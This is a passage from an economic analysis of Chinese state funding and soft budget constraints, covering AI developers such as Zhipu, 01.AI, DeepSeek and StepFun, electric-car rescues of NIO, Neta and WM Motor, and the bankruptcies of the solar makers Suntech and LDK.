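| 01.AI | Outside investors | Hangzhou and its Linping district, October 2026 | No |

State money can reach a company through several layers of funds, so "no sum traced" does not rule out state investment.

### The price war

Price competition probably did much to reduce the number of developers. Developers sell access to their models mainly through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model. The customer pays by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

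Wang reports that the Hundred Model War cut API prices by more than 90 per cent. At a tenth of the old price, a developer needs ten times the usage to keep its revenue level. Models on China's public clouds processed 536.7 trillion tokens in the first half of 2025, nearly five times as many as in the whole of 2024, or close to ten times the earlier pace. But developers also had to process ten times as many tokens, so unless the cost per token also fell by 90 per cent, they had less money for training than before.

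Prices fell so far because customers could easily switch. As DoNews points out, a developer that only sells API access will lose its customers to whoever charges less. Once a company has trained a model, it gains from any sale priced above the cost of running it, so rivals with similar models keep undercutting one another until almost nothing is left to pay for the next training run. Zhipu reached that point in the first half of 2025, when its gross margin on API sales was minus 0.4 per cent, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). For every 100 yuan of API sales, it spent about 100.4 yuan on serving customers, before paying for any research.

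A price war like this can happen without soft budget constraints. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can cover losses on AI from their other businesses, and DeepSeek was backed by a hedge fund. State money mostly affects how long a start-up can match their prices. A city that funds a start-up during a price war is in effect paying for discounts to the start-up's customers, many of whom live elsewhere.

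This kind of competition, in which effort and spending rise while returns fall, is known in China as involution (*neijuan*). Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called the Hundred Model War "a significant waste of resources". Beijing has started a campaign against involution, including draft legal changes that would ban sales below cost, but Wang reports that many in the industry doubt officials will push hard. Cheap models ruin investors' returns, but they also spread AI through the economy, which the government wants.

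In 2026 prices began to rise, at least for the better models. Zhipu and MiniMax both raised their API prices, citing strong demand and limited computing capacity, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). Huxiu reports that Zhipu's average API price roughly doubled between the start of the year and August, though a shift towards more expensive models may explain part of this. Over the same period, its cost of processing a token fell by 80 per cent. Discounting continues among cheaper models. In August Zhipu launched one at about a tenth of the price of its best model.

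### Zhipu's city investors

Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, started at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. In 2025 it raised money from state investors in five cities. According to Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025), it raised more than 1 billion yuan in March from investors that included two Hangzhou state companies. Huafa Group, a state-owned company in Zhuhai, invested 500 million yuan, and Chengdu's high-tech zone also invested. Beijing's AI fund added 200 million yuan in April, and two Shanghai state investors added 1 billion yuan in July.

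These sums total at least 2.2 billion yuan, or closer to 3 billion if the March figure excludes the Zhuhai and Chengdu money. Zhipu had raised a little over 10 billion yuan from all investors before the Shanghai deal, so the cities supplied perhaps a quarter of its money within five months. Each city decided only on its own share, so no ministry had to decide that Zhipu deserved the total.

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million, and it reportedly cut about a fifth of its staff. For the full year, its revenue was 724 million yuan and its adjusted loss was 3.18 billion. The adjusted figure leaves out certain accounting items.

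In the first half of 2026, the reported loss narrowed by 12 per cent, while the adjusted loss widened by about the same proportion.

| Million yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 |
| Research and development | about 1,590 | 2,130 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,750 | 1,960 |
| Items left out of the adjusted loss | 610 | 110 |
| Reported net loss | 2,360 | 2,070 |

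The bottom row is the sum of the two above it. Zhipu's adjusted loss grew by 210 million yuan, but the items it excludes shrank by 500 million, so the reported loss fell by 290 million. Huxiu attributes most of the 500 million to a drop in book losses on financial instruments, from 430 million yuan to 22 million. These instruments were probably shares with buy-back rights. Accounting rules generally treat such shares as debt, and growth in that debt counts as a loss until a stock listing ends the right. No cash leaves the company. A similar non-cash loss accounts for most of Anthropic's reported loss.

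The adjusted loss is the better guide to whether Zhipu can cover its costs. It widened because research spending rose by 540 million yuan, while gross profit rose by only about 160 million. Revenue rose fivefold, but API access had become the main product, and it earns a thinner margin than Zhipu's older business of installing models on customers' own computers. In the terms of the first section's example, customers' spending (V) was growing quickly, but the gross profit Zhipu made from it was not yet growing as fast as the fixed cost (F).

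Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reported that Zhipu's August revenue, multiplied by twelve, came to $1.6 billion, according to the company's managers. By that figure, Zhipu took in nearly as much revenue in August alone as in the whole first half of the year. However, one month is a weak basis for an annual figure, and the company has to buy more computing power as usage grows.

Public investors' demand for Zhipu's shares has been strong but unsteady. The company sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.20 each, which valued it at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion). The price reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, then fell 60 per cent to HK$1,195 by 31 August. It was HK$1,230 at midday on 1 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*, still more than ten times the offer price.

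The cities' money could be called a rescue because few others were investing. Wang reports that state-owned capital supplied 82 per cent of the new money committed to Chinese venture funds in 2024. Zhipu's losses were growing, DeepSeek had just released a strong model for anyone to download, and the price war had wiped out the margin on API sales. Zhipu might well have struggled to raise 2 or 3 billion yuan privately.

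Zhipu's rising valuation is evidence against a soft budget constraint. Patient investors would have marked down a developer in trouble, but Zhipu's valuation rose from a little over 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in July 2025 to $6.7 billion at the listing about six months later. Eleven large investors, including the insurer Taikang Life and a Shanghai fund manager, agreed in advance to buy nearly 70 per cent of the shares on offer. Under Maskin's test, a constraint is soft if funders pay for something they would have refused at the outset had they known the full cost. The cities' investments do not meet that test, because the cities made a lot of money, at least on paper.

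The cities' investment therefore looks more like bridge funding ahead of private investment than a rescue. A good outcome does not prove that the cities had good reasons to invest, and officials who wanted a local AI company might have paid even if its prospects were poor. Bridge funding can also affect the number of developers as much as a rescue can. If Zhipu had run short of money in the middle of 2025, it might have cut its base-model research, as Baichuan and 01.AI did.

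Since then Zhipu has relied on the stock market for money. By the end of June 2026 it had used 93 per cent of the HK$4.9 billion it netted from the listing, and it had 4 billion yuan in cash, enough to cover about another year of adjusted losses at the same rate. In July it sold another HK$31.4 billion of shares (about 27 billion yuan), roughly ten times what the cities had put in during 2025. Some of the buyers may have been state investors, but Zhipu no longer depends on any one city to put in more money.

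### 01.AI after it left the frontier

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023. In September 2026 the company closed the public service that let customers try its models or use them by API. On 28 October it signed an agreement for several hundred million yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou and the city's Linping district, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). In return, 01.AI will set up its headquarters in Linping and build a base there to help businesses adopt AI.

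The company now adapts other firms' open-weight models, including DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, for business customers. Lee says about half its revenue comes from outside China. Whether the deal was a rescue depends on the price and terms. A company with customers abroad may have had other offers, and closing a money-losing service can be a sign of sound management. But the promise of a headquarters looks much like the reinvestment requirements that the General Office had encouraged local governments to drop.

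Either way, Hangzhou's money sustained 01.AI as a company but not as a frontier developer. 01.AI had given up general-purpose models months before the agreement, so Hangzhou did not cause the exit. Nor did it try to reverse the exit, and the sum was too small to do so. Zhipu spends about 80 million yuan a week on research, so even 900 million yuan would cover only about eleven weeks.

A surviving company might one day return to the frontier. Moonshot shifted its focus from its Kimi chatbot back to the underlying models after DeepSeek's success, but it had never stopped training them. Training costs are growing severalfold a year, so a company that has let its research team go would have to spend much more to return than it spent to enter. Hangzhou also has little reason to fund 01.AI's return, because the company can offer local businesses the latest Chinese models without training its own.

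### How many depended on state money

State money raises the number of frontier developers only if at least one would have left the field without it. Evidence of this would be a case in which a developer needed cash, private investors refused and the state provided it. Such cases are hard to find among the eight developers.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can pay for training from their profits, and they also finance their rivals. Tencent, for example, has invested in DeepSeek and, three times, in StepFun. Rich technology companies and needy start-ups are therefore not entirely separate groups.

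DeepSeek, whose success pushed Baichuan and 01.AI out of base models, reached the frontier on private money. Its funding came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer and has the same founder, Liang Wenfeng. DeepSeek took no outside venture capital until June 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that it then raised about 50 billion yuan, of which Liang was putting in 20 billion, and that the largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

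State-backed investors joined DeepSeek's next funding round, in October. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) says early reports of the round's size ranged from $12 billion to $15 billion. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* later put it at nearly $16 billion and said that some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom among the registered investors, along with Tencent, CATL and several private funds. With so many private investors, DeepSeek would almost certainly have stayed in the field without state money.

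State money in a funding round like that may reduce the number of developers. If DeepSeek spends the extra billions on larger training runs, every rival has to spend more to stay within twelve months of the frontier. In the first section's arithmetic, a subsidy to one firm similarly pushed another out.

Moonshot and MiniMax seem to have had other sources of funding too. Moonshot raised $2 billion in the spring of 2026 and had more than 10 billion yuan in cash afterwards, according to DoNews. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in the same month as Zhipu. In the first half of 2026, its adjusted loss of about $290 million was close to Zhipu's, and its revenue was slightly lower. More than 60 per cent of that revenue came from outside mainland China.

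The remaining two developers are Zhipu and StepFun. StepFun, which is based in Shanghai, puts its models into phones and cars. iFeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) reported that StepFun had revenue of only about 500 million yuan in 2025, yet raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 and almost $2.5 billion in May. The May investors included several electronics manufacturers and the Hong Kong Investment Corporation, a fund owned by the Hong Kong government. According to Cnyes's *#階躍星辰 新聞* (2026), this was the corporation's first direct investment in a developer of general-purpose models. Manufacturers that want StepFun's models in their devices have a commercial reason to invest, so the May round does not show that private investors were unwilling to invest.

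StepFun may soon provide a better test of soft budget constraints. On 4 December, Cnyes relayed a Reuters report that the company had suspended its plan to list in Hong Kong. Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, had fallen in an anti-corruption investigation, and regulators were widening their review of technology investments he had supported. StepFun will probably need another large sum for its next models. If it can't list and private investors hesitate, Shanghai's state funds could provide the money, but officials may be wary of investing again while investigators are examining the city's earlier choices. A developer that relies on political backing can therefore lose easy access to state money suddenly, even after years of support.

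On this evidence, state money may have been decisive for one of today's eight developers, Zhipu, and possibly for StepFun. Without it, China might have six or seven frontier developers. This estimate is a judgement about what private investors would have done, and it could be too low for three reasons.

Some of the private money in these rounds originally came from the state. A private venture firm that raised its fund in 2024 most likely got much of it from state-owned investors, but the table would not list a start-up that took the firm's money as state-backed. People outside the funds cannot easily tell how much of Moonshot's or MiniMax's early money came from the state in this way.

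State money also partly replaced investment that Chinese and American rules had driven away. Without those rules, Zhipu might not have needed money from five cities. Cnyes cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that Chinese regulators had told several private companies to turn down American capital unless they had official approval. Yap cites Boston Consulting Group figures showing that Chinese AI start-ups received barely a tenth as much venture money as American AI companies, which received more than $380 billion between 2023 and 2026.

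The state also controls access to the mainland's stock markets, at no cost to itself. In June 2026 the Shanghai exchange clarified how AI developers without sizeable revenue could list there, according to *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026). Zhipu had already announced plans to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, and MiniMax was considering a listing. Mainland exchanges then accepted only six listing applications between July and early November, after 242 in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny*. Part of that drop may be seasonal. Still, developers that count on selling shares to fund their next models depend on regulators' decisions as well as investors' demand.

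### Why chips may limit the field more than money

Money keeps a developer at the frontier only if the developer can use it to buy enough computing power. When the supply of advanced chips is fixed, extra money only changes their price and who gets them.

A hypothetical example shows how the chip supply limits the number of frontier developers. Suppose Chinese developers can get a total of 800,000 advanced chips for training, and a competitive model needs 100,000. At most eight developers can stay at the frontier, however much money they have. If the next generation of models needs 200,000 chips, the maximum falls to four. Giving every developer another billion yuan would only raise the price of the same chips. If sixteen developers shared the chips equally, each would have 50,000 and none could train a competitive model.

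China's supply of advanced chips can grow, but expanding it is hard. Stefanie Kam of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, writes that American-led export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of Chinese factories, and that Chinese chip designers still depend on foreign software. The factories can make fairly advanced chips with older machines, but at higher cost and with more defective chips in each batch. Kam expects the limits on performance to become more severe at the frontier.

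Some developers already seem short of computing power. Zhipu and MiniMax cited limited capacity when they raised their prices, and Caixin reported in July that Moonshot had stopped accepting new subscribers after it released Kimi K3, most likely for the same reason. These shortages are in running models for customers, but training uses much of the same hardware, so a developer with too few chips has to choose between serving current users and training its next model. Money also buys less hardware than it did. Yap notes that the Chinese memory maker CXMT kept raising prices even when Huawei, one of its biggest customers, asked for relief.

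Other evidence suggests that chip supply limits the number of developers less than it seems to. Wang reports that many Chinese data centres built since 2023 stand idle or run at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity. Much of that capacity is probably in the wrong place or uses the wrong chips for training, so China is short of a particular kind of computing power rather than computing power in general. Chinese chips are also becoming more useful. Zhipu runs its models for customers at low cost on a cluster of 100,000 of them, and its board secretary, Xiao Lei, told investors that the industry's main question had shifted from whether Chinese chips work to whether they are profitable to use. Serving customers on Chinese chips frees more of the scarce advanced chips for training, so the supply can support more developers.

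A shortage of chips doesn't appear to have forced any developer out so far. Baichuan and 01.AI left because base models cost too much and DeepSeek had made them hard to sell, and the eight that stayed came closer to the American leaders during 2026. But the leading Chinese developers now have more money. DeepSeek raised around $23 billion in two rounds within five months, more than the $20 billion of venture money that Yap reports for all Chinese start-ups in the first quarter. The next Chinese developer to leave the frontier may therefore have plenty of cash but too few chips. In that case, a city that wanted to keep it there could do more by reserving suitable chips for it than by buying more of its shares.

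## Electric cars: hundreds of entrants and a slow thinning

China's electric-car industry had its rush of entrants several years before AI did. Some carmakers have since run out of money, and local governments have had to decide whether to fund them again, which has rarely happened in AI.

### Counting the carmakers

Wang reports that subsidies, tax breaks and easily obtained local production licences drew in 500 electric-car ventures between 2015 and 2019, and that roughly 400 closed after the subsidies began to shrink in 2020. The figure of 500 probably comes from a Bloomberg count of 486 manufacturers in March 2019. That was more than triple the number two years earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *Shakeout looms for China’s electric car market* (2019). The Truth About Cars' *Doing the Math Yields More Bad News for China's Auto Industry* (2019) quotes Bloomberg as describing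 the 486 as registered manufacturers, so some of them had presumably never built a car.

BNN Bloomberg's *China's Electric Vehicle Bubble Is Starting to Deflate* later compared that figure with the roughly one hundred companies making battery-electric or plug-in hybrid cars in 2023. The difference is about 400, the same as Wang's number of closures. But it probably overstates how many real carmakers failed, because the earlier figure counts companies that had filed paperwork, whether or not they had production lines.

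Other sources give different counts. *China's saw 20,000 new energy vehicle-related company registrations in Q2* (Zhang, 2020) gives a total of 192,000 "related" companies, which must include dealers and parts makers. *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of producers at 200. Wang (2026) gives 129 remaining brands. The number of companies is lower because one company can own several brands, as NIO does with NIO, Onvo and Firefly.

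| Date | Count | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 486 | Registered manufacturers | The Truth About Cars |
| Mid-2020 | 192,000 | "Related" companies of every kind | Zhang |
| 2023 | About 100 | Companies making battery or plug-in cars | BNN Bloomberg |
| 2024 | 200 | Producers | CSIS |
| Published 2026 | 129 | Brands | Wang |

Small carmakers seem to lose their customers well before they disappear. BNN Bloomberg reports that in early 2023 the market went from overcrowded to moderately concentrated on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. A market split equally among ten firms scores 1,000, while a market with one firm at 35 per cent and 65 firms at 1 per cent each scores 1,290, so a market can have many more firms and still be more concentrated.

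### Money for buyers and money for makers

The most careful estimate of total support, from CSIS, is $230.9 billion for 2009 to 2023, which Kennedy breaks down in *China's EV Sector*. CSIS added up five kinds of support, partly by multiplying official rates by sales. For the purchase rebate, it assumed that a quarter of electric cars did not qualify and that local governments added 15 per cent to what the central government paid.

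| Type of support, 2009 to 2023 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Exemption from the 10 per cent sales tax | 117.6 |
| Purchase rebates | 65.7 |
| Research and development | 25.0 |
| Government purchases of electric vehicles | 18.0 |
| Charging points and other infrastructure | 4.5 |

The largest item, tax exemptions, is also the least certain. China's tax authority reported exemptions of $17.2 billion for 2023, while CSIS estimated $39.6 billion, and the two figures for 2022 differ by about the same proportion. If CSIS overestimated the exemptions by that proportion every year, its estimate of total support would fall to about $164 billion. CSIS kept its own figures because the authority had not explained its assumptions or published figures for earlier years. But CSIS left out cheap land, electricity and credit, local governments' purchases of shares, and subsidies to battery makers. It thinks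 this omitted support could be about as large as the support it counted.

Nearly four-fifths of the counted money reached carmakers through their customers. A rebate does not soften a budget constraint, because it is no larger for a failing carmaker than for a healthy one and it stops when people stop buying the cars. It does make room for more firms. In the early years, support was worth more than 40 per cent of sales. In the first section's terms, suppose customers spend 60 of their own money and the state adds 40, so V is 100. With a fixed cost of 4, the market then holds five firms, compared with three if the state adds nothing.

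The central government also used the rebate to favour better cars. In 2019 it halved the payment for cars with a range of at least 400 kilometres, to 25,000 yuan, and raised the minimum range for any payment from 150 to 250 kilometres. A company whose only model had a range of 200 kilometres lost the whole rebate. The government cut the rebate again in 2022 and ended it in 2023, partly because it wanted fewer producers, according to CSIS. By then, total support had fallen to 11.4 per cent of sales.

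Local governments could still keep a particular company open with the kinds of help that CSIS did not count, above all by buying shares.

### Hefei's rescue of NIO

NIO, which sells premium electric cars, lost 11.3 billion yuan in 2019 on revenue of 7.8 billion. Its cars and services cost it about 115 yuan for every 100 yuan they brought in. Its operations used 8.7 billion yuan in cash that year, and it ended the year with less than 1 billion, enough for five or six weeks at that rate.

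In April 2020 a group of state investors led by the city of Hefei agreed to put 7 billion yuan into NIO's main Chinese subsidiary, NIO China, in exchange for 24.1 per cent of it. NIO's *Prospectus Supplement* (2020) sets out the terms. The investors bought in at 15 per cent below the market value of NIO's shares and paid in instalments, and NIO had to add 4.26 billion yuan of its own. NIO also had to put the subsidiary's headquarters in a Hefei development zone, which in return offered rent subsidies, financial support and tax breaks if the subsidiary met certain targets. NIO's examples of these targets are manufacturing capacity, purchasing and car sales, but not profit.

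The contract's redemption clause let the investors demand their money back with 8.5 per cent compound interest if NIO China failed to apply for a stock listing within 48 months or to complete one within 60, or if it sold fewer than 20,000 cars a year for two years running. On the full 7 billion yuan, NIO would have owed about 10.5 billion after five years. But the clause would have been worth little if NIO had gone bankrupt, so the city was still taking a large risk.

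Hefei stood to lose if NIO failed, because JAC, a state-owned carmaker in the city, had already spent more than 2.2 billion yuan on the factory that built NIO's cars. The city also gained key executives, whom NIO moved there from Shanghai, according to the South China Morning Post. A company in trouble can offer to move some of its activities to whichever city will pay, and AI developers may be able to do the same, as discussed in the section on guidance funds.

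NIO's shares then rose more than tenfold in six months, and CnTechPost's *Meet the biggest winner behind NIO's surge* (2020) put the investors' profit at 44.8 billion yuan. This was a paper gain on shares in an unlisted subsidiary. The investors received cash when NIO bought back part of their stake in 2020 and 2021. NIO's chief executive, Li Bin, said the company had paid 7.5 billion yuan for shares that had cost the investors 1.5 billion, according to China Daily's *Anhui leverages new philosophy to succeed* (2022). The investors therefore recovered more than the 7 billion yuan they had promised and still held about 8 per cent of the subsidiary.

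Their next decision is harder to judge. The 48 months ran out in July 2024, and NIO China does not appear to have applied for a listing by then. Buying back the remaining shares on the contract's terms would have cost NIO about 4 billion yuan, according to Longport's *NIO CEO dismisses 'gambling agreement' with Hefei*. Instead, the three state investors agreed that September to invest another 3.3 billion yuan, according to CnEVPost's *Nio announces $470 million investment in Nio China from strategic investors* (2024). NIO was still losing about 5 billion yuan a quarter in mid-2025, according to its results on HKEXnews, so the new investment equalled about two months of losses at that rate.

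A private investor might also have made Hefei's second payment. NIO had 27.2 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments in June 2025, and its *Form 20-F* shows that it raised $1.16 billion from a share sale that September. As long as other investors are buying at a market price, the payment looks more like patient investment than a rescue.

The wider benefits to Hefei are large, but NIO may not deserve all the credit for them. Anhui, Hefei's province, made 252,000 new energy vehicles (mostly battery-electric and plug-in hybrid cars) in 2021 and 1.68 million in 2024, and Gasgoo's *After Hefei, Who Is the Next "Master Strategist"?* attributes the increase to the NIO deal. CLS's *‘Top Venture Capital City’ Hefei* puts the city's own output at 1.37 million in 2025. NIO delivered 326,028 cars that year, so even if it built all of them in Hefei, other carmakers made more than three-quarters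 of the city's total. NIO may have helped to attract them by bringing in suppliers, but they might have come anyway.

### Neta's three sponsors

Neta sold cheaper cars and for a time outsold NIO. Its parent company, Hozon, delivered more than 152,000 cars in 2022, but it lost 18.3 billion yuan between 2021 and 2023. State investors from Tongxiang in Zhejiang, Yichun in Jiangxi and Nanning in Guangxi had put more than 8 billion yuan into the company, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

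In April 2024, investors from the same three places signed a preliminary agreement to put in at least 5 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *Fresh blows to China's troubled EV maker Neta* (2025). Of the three carmakers compared here, Neta comes closest to Kornai's description of a soft budget constraint, because its sponsors offered more money despite years of heavy losses. How much they paid is unclear, but Hozon's later shortage of cash suggests that much of the money either never arrived or went straight to old debts.

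The sponsors' best hope of getting their money back was a stock listing. Hozon applied for one in Hong Kong in June 2024, but the application lapsed in December. That month Neta confirmed that its chief executive had left, and EVMagz reports that several state shareholders pressed for changes in leadership. Those shareholders do not seem to have offered another large sum. In May 2025 an advertising company owed a little over 1 million yuan asked a court to begin bankruptcy proceedings. By September Hozon had about 15 million yuan in cash and owed its workers 460 million in wages, according to Yicai Global's *Hozon Auto Reveals Creditor Claims of Over USD700 Million in Bankruptcy Case*.

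A private investor came forward to rescue Hozon. Gasgoo's *Taiyi Shenglian plans 3 billion yuan restructuring of Neta Auto* (2026) describes a draft plan under which a new partnership would pay 3 billion yuan for about 71 per cent of the company. The partnership replaced Shanzi, a listed car-parts company that was the only bidder to register, according to iFeng. Of the 3 billion yuan, 1.17 billion would go to bankruptcy costs and to debts tied to the assets Hozon keeps. That amount is less than 5 per cent of the more than 26 billion yuan creditors have claimed.

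Huxiu's *救哪吒汽车，太乙真人都来了，关联公司反手涨了25亿* (2026) reported in mid-September that the partnership had not yet received its own capital, and that Hozon had to build at least 2,000 cars in 2026 to keep its manufacturing permits. The plan still needed approval from creditors and a court. In November, AutoPro's *Hãng phá sản rồi ‘sống lại’* (2026) described Neta only as a brand that might survive.

### WM Motor after bankruptcy

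WM Motor, founded in 2015, had factories in Wenzhou, in Zhejiang, and Huanggang, in Hubei. In Hengyang, a city in Hunan, a joint venture owned 96 per cent by the city's state investor and the rest by WM Motor agreed to buy a bankrupt local carmaker, according to Yicai Global's *WM Motor-Backed Hongdian to Take Over Bankrupt Leopaard Motors for USD118.5 Million*. WM Motor was to supply the technology, but in the second half of 2022 it ran short of cash itself and stopped production.

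No city rescued WM Motor as Hefei had rescued NIO. WM went through the courts with assets of about 4 billion yuan and debts of 20.4 billion. According to Internet Info Agency, WM's factories and land often sold for 30 per cent or less of their appraised value, and some lots received no bids.

A court approved a restructuring plan for WM Motor in April 2025, and a Shenzhen car-sales company took it over. In September the new owner said it would restart the Wenzhou plant with "strong support" from the Shanghai and Wenzhou city governments, according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese EV maker WM Motor to restart production*. It aimed to make 10,000 cars that year. BYD, the largest Chinese maker, sells that many battery-electric cars in less than two days. Local support may keep WM Motor on the register of carmakers without making it a serious competitor again.

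### When a local government pays again

One city led NIO's rescue and got the headquarters, while Neta's backers were three distant places that all had to agree. Suppose a rescue costs 10. A city that gains 12 from the rescue will pay for it alone. If three cities each gain 4, the total is the same, but none will pay 10 alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others.

Neta's sponsors reached an agreement in April 2024, when the amount was 5 billion yuan, but did not act together a year later, when creditors' claims were rising towards 26 billion. Having several sponsors may therefore soften a company's budget constraint when it needs a few modest investments, as Zhipu did in 2025, but harden it when it needs one very large payment.

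Market conditions mattered too. A city is more likely to pay if it thinks private money will soon follow. Hefei invested in NIO in 2020, while rebates were still in place and just before investors around the world began buying electric-car shares. NIO's parent was already listed in New York, so private investors could easily buy in. Neta's sponsors had to decide after the rebate had ended and during a price war, and the company never went public.

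Three companies are too few to show how often rescues happen. NIO is famous largely because its rescue worked, while small carmakers that a county quietly supported for years rarely make the news. Still, the comparison suggests that losses alone do not determine when a sponsor stops supporting a company. NIO lost more than 20 billion yuan in the two years before Hefei rescued it, and Neta lost 18.3 billion over three years.

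### The price war and unpaid suppliers

Car factories cost much the same whether they are busy or idle, and in 2020 China's were running at 53 per cent of capacity, according to Fortune (2021). Suppose a factory costs 1 billion yuan a year and makes 50,000 cars, each sold for 20,000 yuan more than its parts and labour cost, so the company breaks even. If it cuts the price by 5,000 yuan and sales double, it makes 500 million yuan. If rivals match the cut and its sales stay the same, it loses 250 million. Every carmaker with an idle production line can make the same calculation, so prices keep falling.

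A carmaker can stay in business longer by paying its suppliers late. If it buys parts worth 500 million yuan a month and pays after six months instead of two, it has an extra 2 billion yuan to use without borrowing from a bank or city. Like the backer in the first section who has already spent 10, a supplier has a reason to continue, because it may lose what the carmaker already owes it if it stops delivering.

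Neta owed its suppliers more than 6 billion yuan, according to EVMagz. TechNode reports that in March 2025 more than 100 suppliers, including the battery makers CATL and Gotion, exchanged over 2 billion yuan of this debt for Neta shares. Private suppliers were thus helping to keep Neta open when its state shareholders seem to have been reluctant to pay more.

Beijing has tried several times to reduce the number of carmakers. In 2021 regulators planned to stop provinces from approving new car factories while existing ones were running too far below capacity. Such a rule limits new capacity but does not close old factories, and it could make a failed carmaker's factory and permits more valuable to a buyer. Cutting the rebate reduced the weakest entrants' income. The national campaign against involution has since made price competition in cars one of its targets, but Wang finds no meaningful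 results from the campaign so far, apart from a few state-arranged mergers.

The shakeout has also been slower than people in the industry expected. In 2019 a senior executive at Beijing Electric Vehicle predicted that only 20 to 30 makers might survive. According to Wang, analysts now expect 15 of the remaining 129 brands to be financially viable by 2030. They may be right about where the market is heading, but the earlier prediction is a reason to doubt that it will get there by 2030.

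### Waste or a useful contest

CSIS leans towards the view that China ended up with a costly surplus of firms. Few Chinese electric-car and battery makers were profitable in 2024, and CSIS argues that in a well-functioning market such a large gap between capacity and demand would have led to mergers and closures. It attributes the surplus to Chinese industrial policy, which it says supports too many companies for too long. But CSIS found that entrepreneurs were also confident of outlasting their rivals. Some would have stayed even without a sponsor, so soft budget constraints cannot explain all of the delay in consolidation.

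The case for China's policies rests on what the surviving carmakers achieved. Mazzocco (2023, *Ilaria Mazzocco Testimony*) told a US congressional commission that the policies came at the right time, when batteries were improving and many foreign carmakers still dismissed electric cars. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars and Tesla 1.64 million. BYD's exports rose about 150 per cent that year, to more than 1 million. Wang attributes the survivors' strength abroad partly to the price war, which forced them to cut costs.

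BYD's success is weaker evidence for having hundreds of entrants than it seems. The company was making cars long before the rush of 2015 to 2019, and rebates and tax exemptions would have helped it even if it had faced fifty domestic rivals instead of five hundred. The other entrants may have helped indirectly by pushing down prices and giving parts makers more customers. In the example based on Qian and Xu's argument, more attempts were worth funding until the next one added less than it cost. Electric cars probably passed that point well before 2019, since many entrants were trying much the same thing.

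Support for buyers therefore probably did more to build the industry than the payments that kept weak carmakers open. Those payments may also have been a small part of total government support. Local governments put 8 billion yuan into Neta, which is about $1.1 billion, or half of one per cent of CSIS's total. Solvent rivals may have lost more than this amount, because they had to compete with Neta's prices while its sponsors and suppliers covered its losses.

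## Solar panels: rescue, surplus capacity and attempts at joint cuts

Chinese solar manufacturers have been through two gluts, one in the early 2010s and one that began in 2023. In the first, cities had to decide whether to support local manufacturers that could not pay their debts. In the second, makers of the industry's main raw material tried to cut output together, and their attempt is a test of whether many firms with local backing can agree to slow down.

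### Suntech, LDK and their home cities

Early state support for China's solar industry came largely as credit. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* reports that the central government named solar a strategic industry in 2010, which encouraged local governments to support their own firms, and that state-owned banks lent those firms large sums, often with guarantees. Physics Today's *Chinese solar industry continues to suffer* (2013) put state-bank lending to the industry at $18 billion.

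Suntech, based in the eastern city of Wuxi, became the world's largest panel maker in 2011, with 11,000 workers, according to Beijing Review's *Suntech Power* (2013). In March 2013 the company failed to repay $541 million to bondholders, and a Wuxi court ordered its largest subsidiary, Wuxi Suntech, to restructure under bankruptcy law. The subsidiary owed more than $2.8 billion, including $1.2 billion to 12 banks, according to PV Tech's *Suntech Wuxi said to owe US$2.8 billion* (2013).

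Greentech Media reported at the time that Wuxi was going to pay to keep the factory and its 10,000 jobs going through the bankruptcy. Weil's *Suntech Power* explains that the Chinese court excluded foreign bondholders from the proceedings because they had lent to the parent company rather than to the subsidiary that owned the factory. The city could therefore protect local jobs without repaying the $541 million. Suntech's investors faced a hard budget constraint but its factory did not, and a bankruptcy that leaves the factory running does not reduce a glut.

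LDK Solar was based in Xinyu, a smaller inland city. Caixin's *Shining a Light on Too Big to Fail in China* (2012) reported that Xinyu had gone out of its way to favor LDK and that the company had become a focus of the local economy. By March 2013, LDK had about $2 billion of debt payments coming due, according to Trefis' *How Suntech’s Bankruptcy Impacts China’s Solar Industry* (2013). That was probably more than a single small city could take on. A month after Suntech's default, LDK reported its seventh straight quarterly loss and partly defaulted on a $24 million bond, according to Asian Legal Business (2013).

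Both companies had local support and both defaulted, so the cases do not show simply that one city let its company fail while the other rescued its own. Trefis took Suntech's bankruptcy as a sign that the central government would not bail out solar firms, but Wuxi's support for the factory suggests that a local government may keep production going even after Beijing refuses to help.

### What local subsidies achieved

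*Ray of Hope* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether city subsidies increased the number of solar firms. The economists collected data on cities' solar policies, patents and output from 2004 to 2020. They compared each city that introduced a subsidy with a weighted average of cities that had not, choosing the weights so that the two followed similar paths before the subsidy. They attributed any later divergence to the subsidy.

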